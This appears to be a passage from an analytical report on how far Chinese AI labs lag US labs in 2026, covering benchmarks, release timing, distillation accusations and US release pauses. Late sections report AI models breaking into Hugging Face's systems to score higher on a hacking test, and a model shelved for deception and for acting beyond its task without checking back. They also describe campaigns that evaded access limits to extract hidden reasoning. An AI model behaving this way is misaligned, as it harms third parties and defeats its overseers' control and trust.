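| 2 months | 1.6-fold | 6.4-fold |
| 5 months | 3-fold | 3.3-fold |
| 8 months | 5.8-fold | 1.7-fold |
| 10.5 months | 10-fold | None |

K3 was about five months behind on Epoch AI's index, which suggests that Chinese labs make up roughly a factor of three of the tenfold difference in compute. On held-out tests, the lag is six to ten months, so they make up less than that and perhaps almost nothing. Even the two-month lag on Artificial Analysis's tests means they don't make up the whole difference. Epoch AI's claim that efficiency would not fully offset a tenfold difference has therefore held up so far.

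Epoch AI's forecast looks weaker. In April, it thought the US–China gap was unlikely to narrow much within two or three years, but the lag on its own index fell from 8.5 months in January to 5.3 in August. Chinese labs may have become more efficient than their rivals, or the difference in compute may have shrunk. The estimates for K3 and the recent delivery of chips to DeepSeek point toward a smaller difference in compute. However, a sevenfold increase in compute for one training run does not show that Moonshot's whole compute budget grew as fast, and Anthropic's was growing about fourfold a year.

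### Release intervals and gains

If Chinese labs are developing faster, they should be releasing models more often or improving more with each release. The table lists the main general-purpose releases of four labs and the number of calendar months between them. Alibaba's row ends in 2025 because it did not have the best Chinese score on Artificial Analysis's index at any of the 2026 dates compared earlier.

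| Lab | Main releases | Months between them |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | R1 (January 2025), R1-0528 (May), V3.1 (August), V3.2 (December), V4 preview (April 2026), V4-Flash-0731 (July) | 4, 3, 4, 4, 3 |
| Moonshot | K2 (July 2025), K2 Thinking (November), K2.5 (January 2026), K2.6 (April), K3 (July), K3.1 Pro (October) | 4, 2, 3, 3, 3 |
| Z.ai | GLM-4.5 (July 2025), GLM-4.6 (September), GLM-4.7 (December), GLM-5 (February 2026), GLM-5.2 (June) | 2, 3, 2, 4 |
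| Alibaba | Qwen3 (April 2025), Qwen3 thinking update (July), Qwen3-Max (September) | 3, 2 |

Release intervals have not clearly shortened at any of these Chinese labs. Moonshot has released a model about every three months since late 2025, and DeepSeek has released models no faster in 2026 than in 2025. US labs now release more often. Anthropic released at least nine models between February and November 2026, about one every five weeks, counting its Opus line and its larger models. OpenAI went from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 Astra in eleven months, with at least five models in between.

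Gains vary widely between releases. On one version of Artificial Analysis's index, K2.6 scored 43 and K3 scored 57, a rise of 14 points in three months. K3.1 Pro then added only 3 points on a later, harder version. Moonshot AI reports a rise from 56% to 61% between K3 and K3.1 Pro on its internal test of long coding tasks. The smaller gain makes sense because K3.1 Pro is K3 with more post-training. DeepSeek's July update also came from post-training, with the same architecture and size as the April preview.

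A better measure of pace is how fast each country's highest score on Epoch AI's index has risen, because this does not depend on how labs divide their progress into releases.

| Period | Chinese record, points a year | US record, points a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 16.1 | 16.5 |
| 2025 | 13.4 | 12.4 |
| January to June 2026 | 14.3 | 14.9 |
| January to 13 August 2026 | 17.6 | 12.1 |

Through the end of June 2026, the two records rose at almost the same speed, and the Chinese record rose more slowly than it had in 2024. The last row differs greatly because it adds only one important release, K3, and stops before the next US record. One model is weak evidence of a faster pace. There is better evidence of a real change on Artificial Analysis's tests, where Chinese labs had been gaining faster since the autumn of 2025.

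### AI systems as researchers

AI systems that help with research could most benefit the labs with the most compute. US labs can run more copies of better models, so Epoch AI expects the capability gap to widen within a few years even if the difference in compute stays the same. In April, it judged the effect to be noticeable at most. By October, it found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at customer prices, was doubling roughly every month.

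Chinese labs are also using their own models to speed up development. Moonshot says that an early version of K3 did most of the team's work optimizing kernels, the low-level programs that run a model's calculations on a chip. In the company's own test of kernel optimization, K3 was competitive with Claude Fable 5. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said at the leaked meeting that the first aim for each new model is to make it useful to DeepSeek itself, so that the company can build the next version faster (translated by Momentum Works, 2026).

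A lab with little compute has to choose between research and customers, because chips that are serving subscribers can't also run experiments or AI systems that do research. According to genaiassembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, Moonshot paused new subscriptions after K3's launch because it had run short of compute.

So far, China's lag has not grown despite the advantage of US labs in this area. Anthropic's acceleration seems to have begun around October 2025, yet the lag on Epoch AI's index shrank between January and August 2026.

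### Views from inside the labs

Chinese lab leaders tend to describe a larger gap than benchmark scores indicate. Tang Jie said the gap may be widening. According to the summary site Stellar Moments, his reason was that Chinese labs compare themselves on public scores that "make ourselves feel good", while the real US frontier stays out of sight. At the same event, Junyang Lin of Alibaba's Qwen team estimated that the US has ten to a hundred times as much research compute as China.

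According to the leaked minutes, Liang thinks DeepSeek is 12 to 18 months behind the leading US companies, with about a twentieth of their computing power, and wants to cut the gap to three to six months. He was asking investors for money at the time, so he had reason to present the chip shortage as the main problem, but also not to exaggerate how far behind DeepSeek was.

Liang blamed the whole gap on differences in compute, but his other answers suggest that data matters too. He said half of DeepSeek's core researchers were labelling data, Chinese labs had worked on this seriously for only about half a year, and the obstacle was time more than money. He expected them to largely solve the problem within a year. If he is right, some of the catching up in 2026 and 2027 will be a one-off gain from better data. He also said he saw no ceiling to the scaling of language models in either China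 or the US, which contradicts the plateau explanation.

*The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs*, from the newsletter AI Proem, reports a less flattering account from staff at Chinese labs. They said many labs wait for DeepSeek to release a strong base model and then improve it with post-training. A US lab might pay around $10 million for one or two months of exclusive use of a set of expert-labelled data. Chinese labs then buy part of the same set for $1–2 million. On this account, being "months behind" means waiting for the exclusivity to end and then training on the data.

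These claims are off the record, and the writer points out that they leave out much real engineering. They also fit early 2026 better than the rest of the year. K3 has its own architecture and scored 13 points higher than DeepSeek V4 Pro on Artificial Analysis's index, so Moonshot was evidently not waiting for DeepSeek. But if labs do buy data this way, their lag can't be shorter than the exclusivity period plus training time.

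Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that China was "right behind us", while he was lobbying for permission to sell chips there. Blablová and Rahman (2025) answered in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* that Chinese developers had trained more than 90% of 130 notable language models on Western hardware.

Lambert, who writes Interconnects, says Chinese labs have abundant talent and enough compute to keep up on established benchmarks, but he expects them to have trouble with funding, possibly as early as late 2026. That had not happened by the summer, when Moonshot raised $3.5 billion at a valuation of $35 billion. DeepSeek put a further funding round on hold in July, but Fortune's sources attributed this partly to Liang's annoyance about the leak. Lambert estimates that a funding shortage would take three to nine months to affect the models, so one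 that began at the end of 2026 would affect their scores during 2027.

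## Training on the outputs of US models

Distillation could explain how Chinese labs stay within months of the frontier with about a tenth of the compute, and why they rarely pass it. A lab that trains on a stronger model's outputs improves quickly when it is far behind that model but gains less as it catches up. Several Chinese labs very probably did this on a large scale, although nearly all the evidence comes from their US rivals and the US government. How much it helped them is harder to establish.

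### Teachers and students

In the original sense of the word, distillation trains one model, the student, on the probabilities that a stronger model, the teacher, gives to every possible next fragment of text. If p is the teacher's probability for a fragment and q is the student's, training minimizes

loss = −Σ p × ln(q)

where the sum covers all possible fragments. Customers of a closed model normally see only the text it writes. A lab that trains on this text minimizes −ln(q) for the one fragment the teacher happened to choose. Over many examples the average comes to the same thing, so text alone is enough, but the lab needs more of it.

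The loss is lowest when q equals p, which means the student copies the teacher exactly, including its mistakes. A lab that relies on distillation should therefore catch up but not overtake. The limit isn't strict, because a lab can collect several answers to each problem and keep only those that pass a check, which can make the student more reliable than the teacher on problems the teacher sometimes solves. It can also combine teachers with different strengths. But distillation gives the student no examples of how to solve problems that no teacher can solve. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, accordingly describes the practice as making China a faster follower.

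### The accusations

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) bases the attribution on IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, matching observations by other companies. DeepSeek had Claude produce step-by-step reasoning and grade answers, while Moonshot and MiniMax concentrated on coding and tool use. When a new Claude model came out, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within a day. Ordinary customers might also switch that quickly, so the switch is weaker evidence than the metadata, which Anthropic says matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

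OpenAI made a similar complaint that month, telling a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had bypassed its access restrictions to collect outputs, according to Just Security. In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of the largest such campaign it knew of. CyberScoop puts it at 28.8 million exchanges through 25,000 accounts, and *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) gives its dates as 22 April to 5 June.

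Within about a week of Kimi K3's release in July, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 to build it (Chow (2026), in *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*).

The US government's fullest accusation followed on 8 September, in a joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026). The agencies say that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Z.ai and a smaller company, StepFun, have extracted billions of tokens from US models since at least late 2024, and that distillation is the core of these companies' development strategy.

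Part of the agencies' account can't be right as written. They include GPT-5 among the US models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but GPT-5 came out in August 2025, seven months after R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but then their dates are wrong.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, describes attempts to extract the reasoning that its models normally hide from users. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, reports that the activity built up gradually from 1 July. OpenAI counted 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, and had found 15,000 suspicious users by 28 July, when it stopped the campaign. It attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to people working for Moonshot and said it was unclear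 whether the rest was connected. K3 was already out by late July, so most of what the campaign collected could only have helped a later model.

### Denials and public evidence

China's Ministry of Commerce replied on 9 September that the US accusations lacked factual and legal grounds and that distillation is a common, neutral technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. The ministry is right about distillation in general, which US labs use to make small versions of their own models, but the dispute is about using a rival's model without permission.

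Moonshot's defence is that K3 improved because of its original architecture (佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, "After two quiet months for Chinese models, has Kimi K3.1 Pro saved face?"). The architecture is original in several respects, but a lab can invent a more efficient way to train a model and still train it partly on Claude's answers.

Randy Xia, a Moonshot employee, made a more specific objection, reported in 华尔街见闻's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼* ("White House official accuses Kimi of copying Anthropic; Kimi employee hits back"). Xia said Fable 5 came out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, and joked that building a frontier model in 15 days must be a world record. By scaling01's dates, the interval was 37 days, which is still too short to pretrain a model of K3's size, so Fable 5's outputs can't have been the foundation of K3.

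They could have contributed to its final training, though. DeepSeek used 800,000 examples to teach smaller models to reason like R1. At the rate Anthropic alleges for Alibaba, about 650,000 exchanges a day, a lab could collect that many in little more than a day. Training K3 on 800,000 examples, about 4 billion tokens, would take roughly 0.01% of the compute that Cunningham's assumptions imply for its pretraining.

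None of the accusers has published request logs or any of the training data. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes researchers who objected to the lack of evidence for Kratsios's claim, and Johnson points out that OpenAI gave no technical grounds for linking the July activity to Moonshot. Security concerns could plausibly explain why these details were withheld, but outsiders can't verify the attribution without them.

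Researchers can look for traces of distillation without the labs' help by comparing the words and phrases that different models use unusually often. Epoch AI says such comparisons could suggest that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to Gemini's. It is unsure how much weight to give them, partly because people have also suggested that Anthropic's models contain data from DeepSeek's. The web is full of text written by AI models, so a model can pick up a rival's phrasing even if its developer never sent the rival a request.

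### How much distillation can save

The best public experiment is DeepSeek's own. It trained four of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on R1's outputs, with these results in percent:

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
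| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

AIME is a competition for strong school mathematicians, and MATH is a set of mostly easier problems. R1 has 671 billion parameters in total, so even the largest student is about a twentieth of its size. That student's score was 97% of R1's on MATH and 91% of R1's on AIME, but only 87% of R1's on GPQA, whose science questions depend more on knowledge. The smallest student did well on MATH but not much better than guessing on GPQA, where each question has four options. No student beat R1 on any of the three tests.

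Epoch AI estimates that distillation reduced the pretraining compute needed to reach a given GPQA score by several times, and a given MATH score by multiple orders of magnitude. It distrusts the larger figure because labs can get very large savings when they target one narrow skill. For broader ability, it cites Olmo 3, an open model that outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation was only part of Olmo 3's training method, so sixfold is an upper limit on its contribution. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini probably has several times fewer parameters than GPT-5, and human voters preferred the larger model only about 56% of the time, though the smaller one does much worse on some other tests. From these rough comparisons, Epoch AI concludes that distillation can reduce the compute needed by several times, but probably not tenfold.

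If the leader's effective compute grows 14-fold a year, as Gundlach and colleagues assume, a threefold saving from distillation is worth about five months. K3's lag on Epoch AI's index implied that Chinese labs were making up about a factor of three, and distillation could account for all of that without any Chinese inventions. But distillation can explain a shrinking lag only if the saving grows. On Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, the lag fell from 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 to 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, and an increase in the saving of about 1.6 times would be enough to produce that drop.

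Labs seem to have had more than enough data. Epoch AI compares the 4 billion tokens that DeepSeek used with the 100 billion that MiniMax may have obtained from Claude, assuming 10 million exchanges of 10,000 tokens each. The same assumption about length gives these totals for Anthropic's final figures:

| Company | Alleged exchanges with Claude | Approximate tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.5 billion |
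| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 34 billion |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 130 billion |
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | 288 billion |

Even if exchanges averaged only 1,000 tokens, MiniMax would still have collected 13 billion tokens. Alibaba's total, collected in about six weeks, exceeds those of the other three companies combined. The larger total could mean that distillation was increasing, or that Anthropic had become better at detecting it.

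The companies with the most alleged exchanges did not have the best models. DeepSeek V4 Pro and MiniMax's M3 had the same score on Artificial Analysis's index in June, although Anthropic attributed almost ninety times as many exchanges to MiniMax as to DeepSeek. Moonshot then overtook both, and Alibaba did not lead in any of the 2026 scores compared above. Comparing exchanges with scores is crude, since Anthropic could count only what it detected on its own models. The Frontier Model Forum, a US industry body, says a student model's abilities also depend on the compute available to train it. Still, the figures are hard to reconcile with the agencies' claim that distillation is the core of these companies' development. If it were, the volume of outputs should matter more than it seems to.

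### Reinforcement learning after distillation

Copying a teacher model's answers does not fully prepare a student model for long tasks. The student learns how the teacher continued from the teacher's own earlier steps. When it works on its own, it makes different mistakes and gets into situations that the examples don't cover. In reinforcement learning, the student practises from the situations it reaches itself, so it can learn to recover from its own errors and find solutions that no teacher has shown it.

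Epoch AI, citing Lambert, argues that labs will still need large-scale reinforcement learning to produce models that reason well across many kinds of tasks, which means building thousands of realistic practice environments and paying for the compute. Moonshot AI says it had to rework its training software, its test environments and the way it schedules attempts for K3.1 Pro before extra compute brought predictable gains.

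Anthropic says that labs also used Claude to write tens of thousands of practice tasks for reinforcement learning, and that DeepSeek used it to score attempts. A lab that does this still trains its model by trial and error, but partly on tasks written or scored by a rival's model, so its progress in reinforcement learning is weaker evidence of independent development than it first appears.

### The tightening of summer 2026

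If Chinese progress depends heavily on distillation, it should slow after US labs restrict access to their models' outputs. Events in the second half of 2026 came close to testing this prediction.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Early July | OpenAI first detects attempts to extract its models' hidden reasoning |
| Mid-July | Moonshot releases Kimi K3 |
| 28 July | OpenAI stops the campaign |
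| Late July to late October | Chinese labs release mainly fast, cheap "Flash" models |
| 8 September | US agencies accuse six Chinese companies and recommend further defences |
| September | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5 |
| 23 October | Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| November | OpenAI releases GPT-6.2 Astra, with stronger protection for its reasoning |

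The tightening has taken place over several months. Anthropic was already describing new defences in February. OpenAI has been closing thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, and the number rose markedly in the summer, according to 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026) ("Mass account bans are here! OpenAI goes to war on distillation").

In 佘's account of how the quiet months looked from China, US labs were releasing one flagship after another, Chinese labs had little to show, and many people concluded that the new defences had removed the means by which Chinese labs were advancing. Then K3.1 Pro cut the gap between the best open-weight and closed models on Artificial Analysis's index from 12 points to 3. 佘 calls this the most direct counterexample to the claim that Chinese models depend entirely on distillation.

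The quiet period is poor evidence for distillation. A lab needs months to turn new data into a finished model, so defences introduced in late July could hardly have caused the lack of releases in August. Moonshot's three-month gap between flagships was also normal for the company, and progress continued in the meantime. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash-1017 scored 57% on Artificial Analysis's hacking index, compared with 41% for K3.

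K3.1 Pro is somewhat better evidence against heavy dependence on US outputs, but it is not decisive. Artificial Analysis scored K3 at 44 and K3.1 Pro at 55 on the same version of its index, a large gain for three months in which US outputs were becoming harder to get. (K3.1 Pro's December score of 47 comes from a revised index, so comparing it with K3's 44 probably understates the gain.) But K3.1 Pro is K3 with more post-training, and Moonshot had finished the underlying model before OpenAI stopped the July campaign. Moonshot could also have used outputs collected earlier. K3.1 Pro is also only one model, from the most successful Chinese lab of the year.

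The defences were also incomplete. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November, reports the company's attempts to extract hidden reasoning from its own models. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, puts the success rate at 54.0% for GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% for GPT-6.2 Astra. The better-protected GPT-6.2 Astra came out after K3.1 Pro. OpenAI also found that student models trained on the exact reasoning did better at coding and defensive security work than those trained on the summaries customers see. Protecting the reasoning should therefore make distillation less useful, but a lab can still train on summaries and answers.

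Even a complete block might not have shown up by October. In Gan's model, take a follower that is 12 points behind and gets 1.6 of its 2 points a month from the leader. Suppose, for illustration, that distillation supplies half of that 1.6 and US labs stop all of it at once. The follower's pace drops to 1.2 points a month, and after t months

gap = 24 − 12 × e^(−0.067t)

After three months, the gap is about 14 points, an increase of 2, which is within the margin of error of most index scores. After a year it is nearly 19, which would be easy to detect. If the new defences hold, Chinese flagships released in the second half of 2027 will be a much better test than K3.1 Pro.

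### Uneven skills

The Decoder sees signs of distillation in Kimi K3's weak hacking results. Anthropic blocks advanced requests about cyberattacks, so Claude's answers contain few examples to learn from, and one would expect a model trained on them to be weak at hacking, as K3 is. Scaling01 proposed hacking as a test for the same reason.

Other Chinese models fit the argument less well. The US agencies also say Z.ai took billions of tokens from GPT-5.5, but its GLM-5.2 was closer to the frontier in hacking than overall. K3's weakness did not last long either. Franzen reports that K3.1 Pro raised Moonshot's score on the hacking index from 41% to 64%, and on a related test from 58% to 95%. If missing examples from Claude had caused the weakness, more training without those examples should not have removed it so quickly. Moonshot could have found examples elsewhere, perhaps in the OpenAI reasoning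 it allegedly collected in July. But its own reinforcement learning is a simpler explanation, since a computer can check whether an attack worked.

K3.1 Pro is also uneven in a way that blocked outputs do not easily explain. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests practical tasks on a computer's command line, Artificial Analysis scored K3 at 13% and K3.1 Pro at 67%. On a version for scientific work, Moonshot itself reported 38% for K3.1 Pro, 63% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 68% for GPT-6 Astra. Scores on other science tests rose by only 2 points. US models answer most scientific questions freely, so a lab relying on distillation could have copied those skills. The pattern looks more like the result of Moonshot focusing on certain kinds of task.

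A fairer test would include Western companies behind the frontier that nobody accuses of distilling Claude, such as Amazon. If Ergo also does worse at hacking than its coding scores suggest, blocked outputs are probably not the cause of the gap.

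## Release dates and unreleased models

Analysts usually measure China's lag by comparing public release dates, but labs finish their models weeks or months before releasing them. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic also paused training and cancelled or postponed releases. The public gap can therefore be smaller than the gap between what the labs have built. This explains the narrowing since early 2025 only if US labs now hold models back longer than they did then, and there is little evidence that they do.

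### How waiting changes the gap

Suppose a US lab finishes a model and releases it u days later. A Chinese lab then finishes an equally good model and releases it after c days. If the built lag is the time between the two completion dates, then

public lag = built lag − u + c

If the built lag is 200 days, and US labs wait 100 days to release a model while Chinese labs wait 20, the public lag is 120 days. As long as both waits stay the same, the public lag changes only when the built lag does.

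Holding back a US model narrows the point gap immediately, because the best public US score is lower than it would have been. It affects the time lag only once a Chinese model reaches the withheld model's level. Kimi K3 scored well below Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's index, so, as scaling01 points out, Mythos's dates don't affect K3's lag there.

### The Mythos dates

Anthropic's staff could use Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, according to the system card, Anthropic's report on the model's abilities and risks. The company announced the model 42 days later, on 7 April, and gave access only to selected partners. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, after another 63 days.

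The table shows how much the choice of date matters. The middle column assumes that Kimi K3.1 Pro was the first Chinese model to reach the level of Mythos, because it passed Fable 5 on Artificial Analysis's Progress Index and scaling01 estimated that Fable 5 was only slightly weaker than Mythos Preview. The last column uses the later date that scaling01 projected in July from the trend on Epoch AI's index.

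| Lag measured from | To K3.1 Pro, 23 October 2026 | To the projected date, 7 March 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Staff access, 24 February | 241 days (7.9 months) | 376 days (12.4 months) |
| Announcement, 7 April | 199 days (6.5 months) | 334 days (11.0 months) |
| Fable 5's release, 9 June | 136 days (4.5 months) | 271 days (8.9 months) |

The choice between the February and June dates changes the lag by about three and a half months, slightly more than China's lag on Epoch AI's index fell between January and August 2026. The June date is the relevant one for a company choosing a model. February is more relevant if a government is worried about which country will first have a model that can find security flaws or speed up AI research.

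The longer figures need some caution. The version that staff had in February may not have been the one Anthropic announced in April. scaling01 thinks Fable 5 is a smaller model distilled from Mythos, with extra safety training. If so, Anthropic spent part of the 105 days making Fable 5. The 241-day figure runs from an internal US date to a public Chinese one, so it overstates the lag between when the two models were built by however long Moonshot held K3.1 Pro before release.

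Anthropic's wait probably made K3 look closer to the US frontier on Artificial Analysis's index. Fable 5, the first public US model to score higher than K3 on that index, came out 37 days before K3. If Mythos Preview would also have scored higher, Anthropic's staff had been using a better model for 142 days when K3 came out.

### Whether the waits have grown

US companies have held back finished models since at least GPT-4. Cloutier and colleagues' figures put the wait between the end of training and public release at 218 days for GPT-4 and about 114 days for Mythos and Fable 5, if Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February. If nothing else changed, that fall of about 104 days would lengthen the public lag by the same amount. However, two models from different companies are a small sample, and GPT-4 dates from well before the gap began to narrow.

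A better comparison would use the models that Chinese labs matched at each end of the period. On the Progress Index, DeepSeek-R1 matched OpenAI's o1-preview after 130 days. K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1 after 52 days, counting to K3.1 Pro's release on 23 October rather than to when Moonshot later published the weights. Longer US waits between training and release could explain the entire fall if Anthropic held Fable 5.1 for 78 days longer than OpenAI held o1-preview. In mid-July, scaling01 presumed that Fable 5.1 had already finished training, which would mean it waited at least six weeks before its release at the start of September. Without a similar figure for o1-preview, we can't tell whether the wait grew.

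scaling01 also made a bolder claim in July, that if Anthropic and OpenAI had already released Fable 5.1 and GPT-6, nobody would be talking about a Chinese catch-up. That was partly right, since K3 soon dropped down Artificial Analysis's index once new US models came out. But in October K3.1 Pro scored slightly higher on that index than both Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, though GPT-6 Astra was still clearly ahead in hacking.

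Less is known about how long Chinese labs wait to release a model after training it. scaling01 guesses that more thorough safety testing in the US adds about a month to the real gap, but doesn't say when any Chinese model finished training. K3.1 Pro, which is K3 with more post-training, gives a rough upper limit because it came out 99 days after K3. If Moonshot started the extra training after releasing K3, training and testing together took at most 99 days. The wait after training would then have been shorter than the 105 days between staff access to Mythos and Fable 5's release. However, Moonshot may have started earlier.

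### The pauses of 2026

The year's first delay came from the Trump administration. In June, it asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and approved access customer by customer (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*). GPT-5.6 Sol launched on 9 July, after a short delay.

The next delay came after OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while trying to score higher on a hacking test. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach forced OpenAI to pause model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, then rated Astra as the company's first model with "Critical" hacking ability, which meant it needed stronger safeguards.

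On 28 September, OpenAI cancelled the October release of its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company had found high levels of deception in the model and that it would go beyond its task without checking back. OpenAI therefore had a newer, unreleased model when K3.1 Pro came within three points of the frontier on 23 October. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led that day, so GPT-6.1 Astra would have widened the gap only if it had beaten Opus.

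Anthropic announced its own restrictions on 30 November, in an essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes him as saying that the company had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" until it could improve the filters that detect misuse. It had also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model. Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment work. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the models already on sale remain available and that Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical staff away from work on advancing the frontier.

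### Six weeks or three days

Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*) because the top US labs are usually within a few months of one another and seldom lead Chinese models by more than 6–12 months. The AI Futures Project disagrees, and uses its model to estimate that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, says this estimate is probably slightly too low.

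The two figures measure different things. Anthropic's next model may well come out six weeks late. But the company is still doing research, so it can make most of the discoveries it would have made in those weeks and use them in that model or a later one.

Either figure is too small to see in the public gap. At the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, six weeks of progress adds about 1.6 points and three days adds about 0.1, both within the margin of error of most scores.

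Another of Anthropic's measures could matter more. As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help develop better ones (Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). If it continued this practice as AI took over more of the research, Lifland would expect the full automation of AI research to come about two weeks later, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The delay grows less than proportionally with the wait, because researchers carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

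### Telling caution from a plateau

If US labs choose to delay releases, their public scores rise more slowly and the point gap shrinks, just as they would in a plateau. The two cases can be distinguished when the delay ends, because only a lab that has been holding back gains can then release them all at once.

US scores jumped after the slow periods of 2026. No US model set a record on Epoch AI's index between 9 June and 13 August, but the US models released in September overtook K3 on Artificial Analysis's tests. After OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 raised the best score on Artificial Analysis's index by at least seven points in November.

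These releases are better evidence than what the companies say. In September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically fast" since about the summer. That contradicts the plateau explanation, but a company whose progress had stalled would also have reason to present the stall as caution. Readers of StanislavKrym's post raised a related doubt. One asked whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would have turned to post-training anyway, in which case it would give up little by pausing.

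The delay of GPT-6.1 Astra suggests a possibility between caution and a plateau. Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that OpenAI said the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, but that the company had to balance this against unauthorized behaviour. If more persistent models are also harder to keep within their instructions, safe gains could become scarce even while raw capability keeps rising. Labs with lower safety standards could then catch up in publicly released models. So far the delay looks modest, since OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, about a month after GPT-6.1 Astra was due.

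If US labs choose to hold back models, Chinese labs can also look faster than they are. The point gap on Epoch AI's index narrowed between 1 July and 13 August. The US standstill in those weeks accounts for a little under half of the narrowing, and K3 accounts for the rest. Withheld models may explain the standstill, but not K3's score.

A growing gap could also be partly causing the pauses. Another reader of StanislavKrym's post suggests that US labs are willing to slow down because distillation has become harder and Chinese labs have started to fall behind. Nothing in Amodei's stated reasons confirms this.

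### What a longer pause could reveal

If US labs stopped advancing for a known period, the progress of Chinese labs in that time would show how much of their speed comes from their own work. Six weeks is too short to show this. In Gan's model of a halted leader, a follower that starts 12 points behind and had been gaining 2 points a month, 80% of it from the leader, would gain about 2.5 points in six weeks. A follower at the same pace that relied entirely on its own research would gain 2.8. After six months, the gains would be about 8 and 12 points, a difference large enough to measure.

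A halt of that length looks unlikely. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". One company's delay also does not stop its US rivals.

If US labs paused releases but kept training, Chinese labs would have no new outputs to distil, so a slowdown in China would suggest that they had depended on those outputs. If US labs instead stopped training but kept selling their existing models, Chinese labs could keep learning from those models until they caught up. Any clear progress after that would have to come largely from their own work.

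Outsiders would need to know when labs finish their models, as well as when they release them, to interpret either kind of pause. Anthropic's delayed model will not start pretraining before January 2027, and outsiders can't measure its effect on the time lag until a Chinese lab matches it. At the lags seen in 2026, that is unlikely to happen before the end of 2027.
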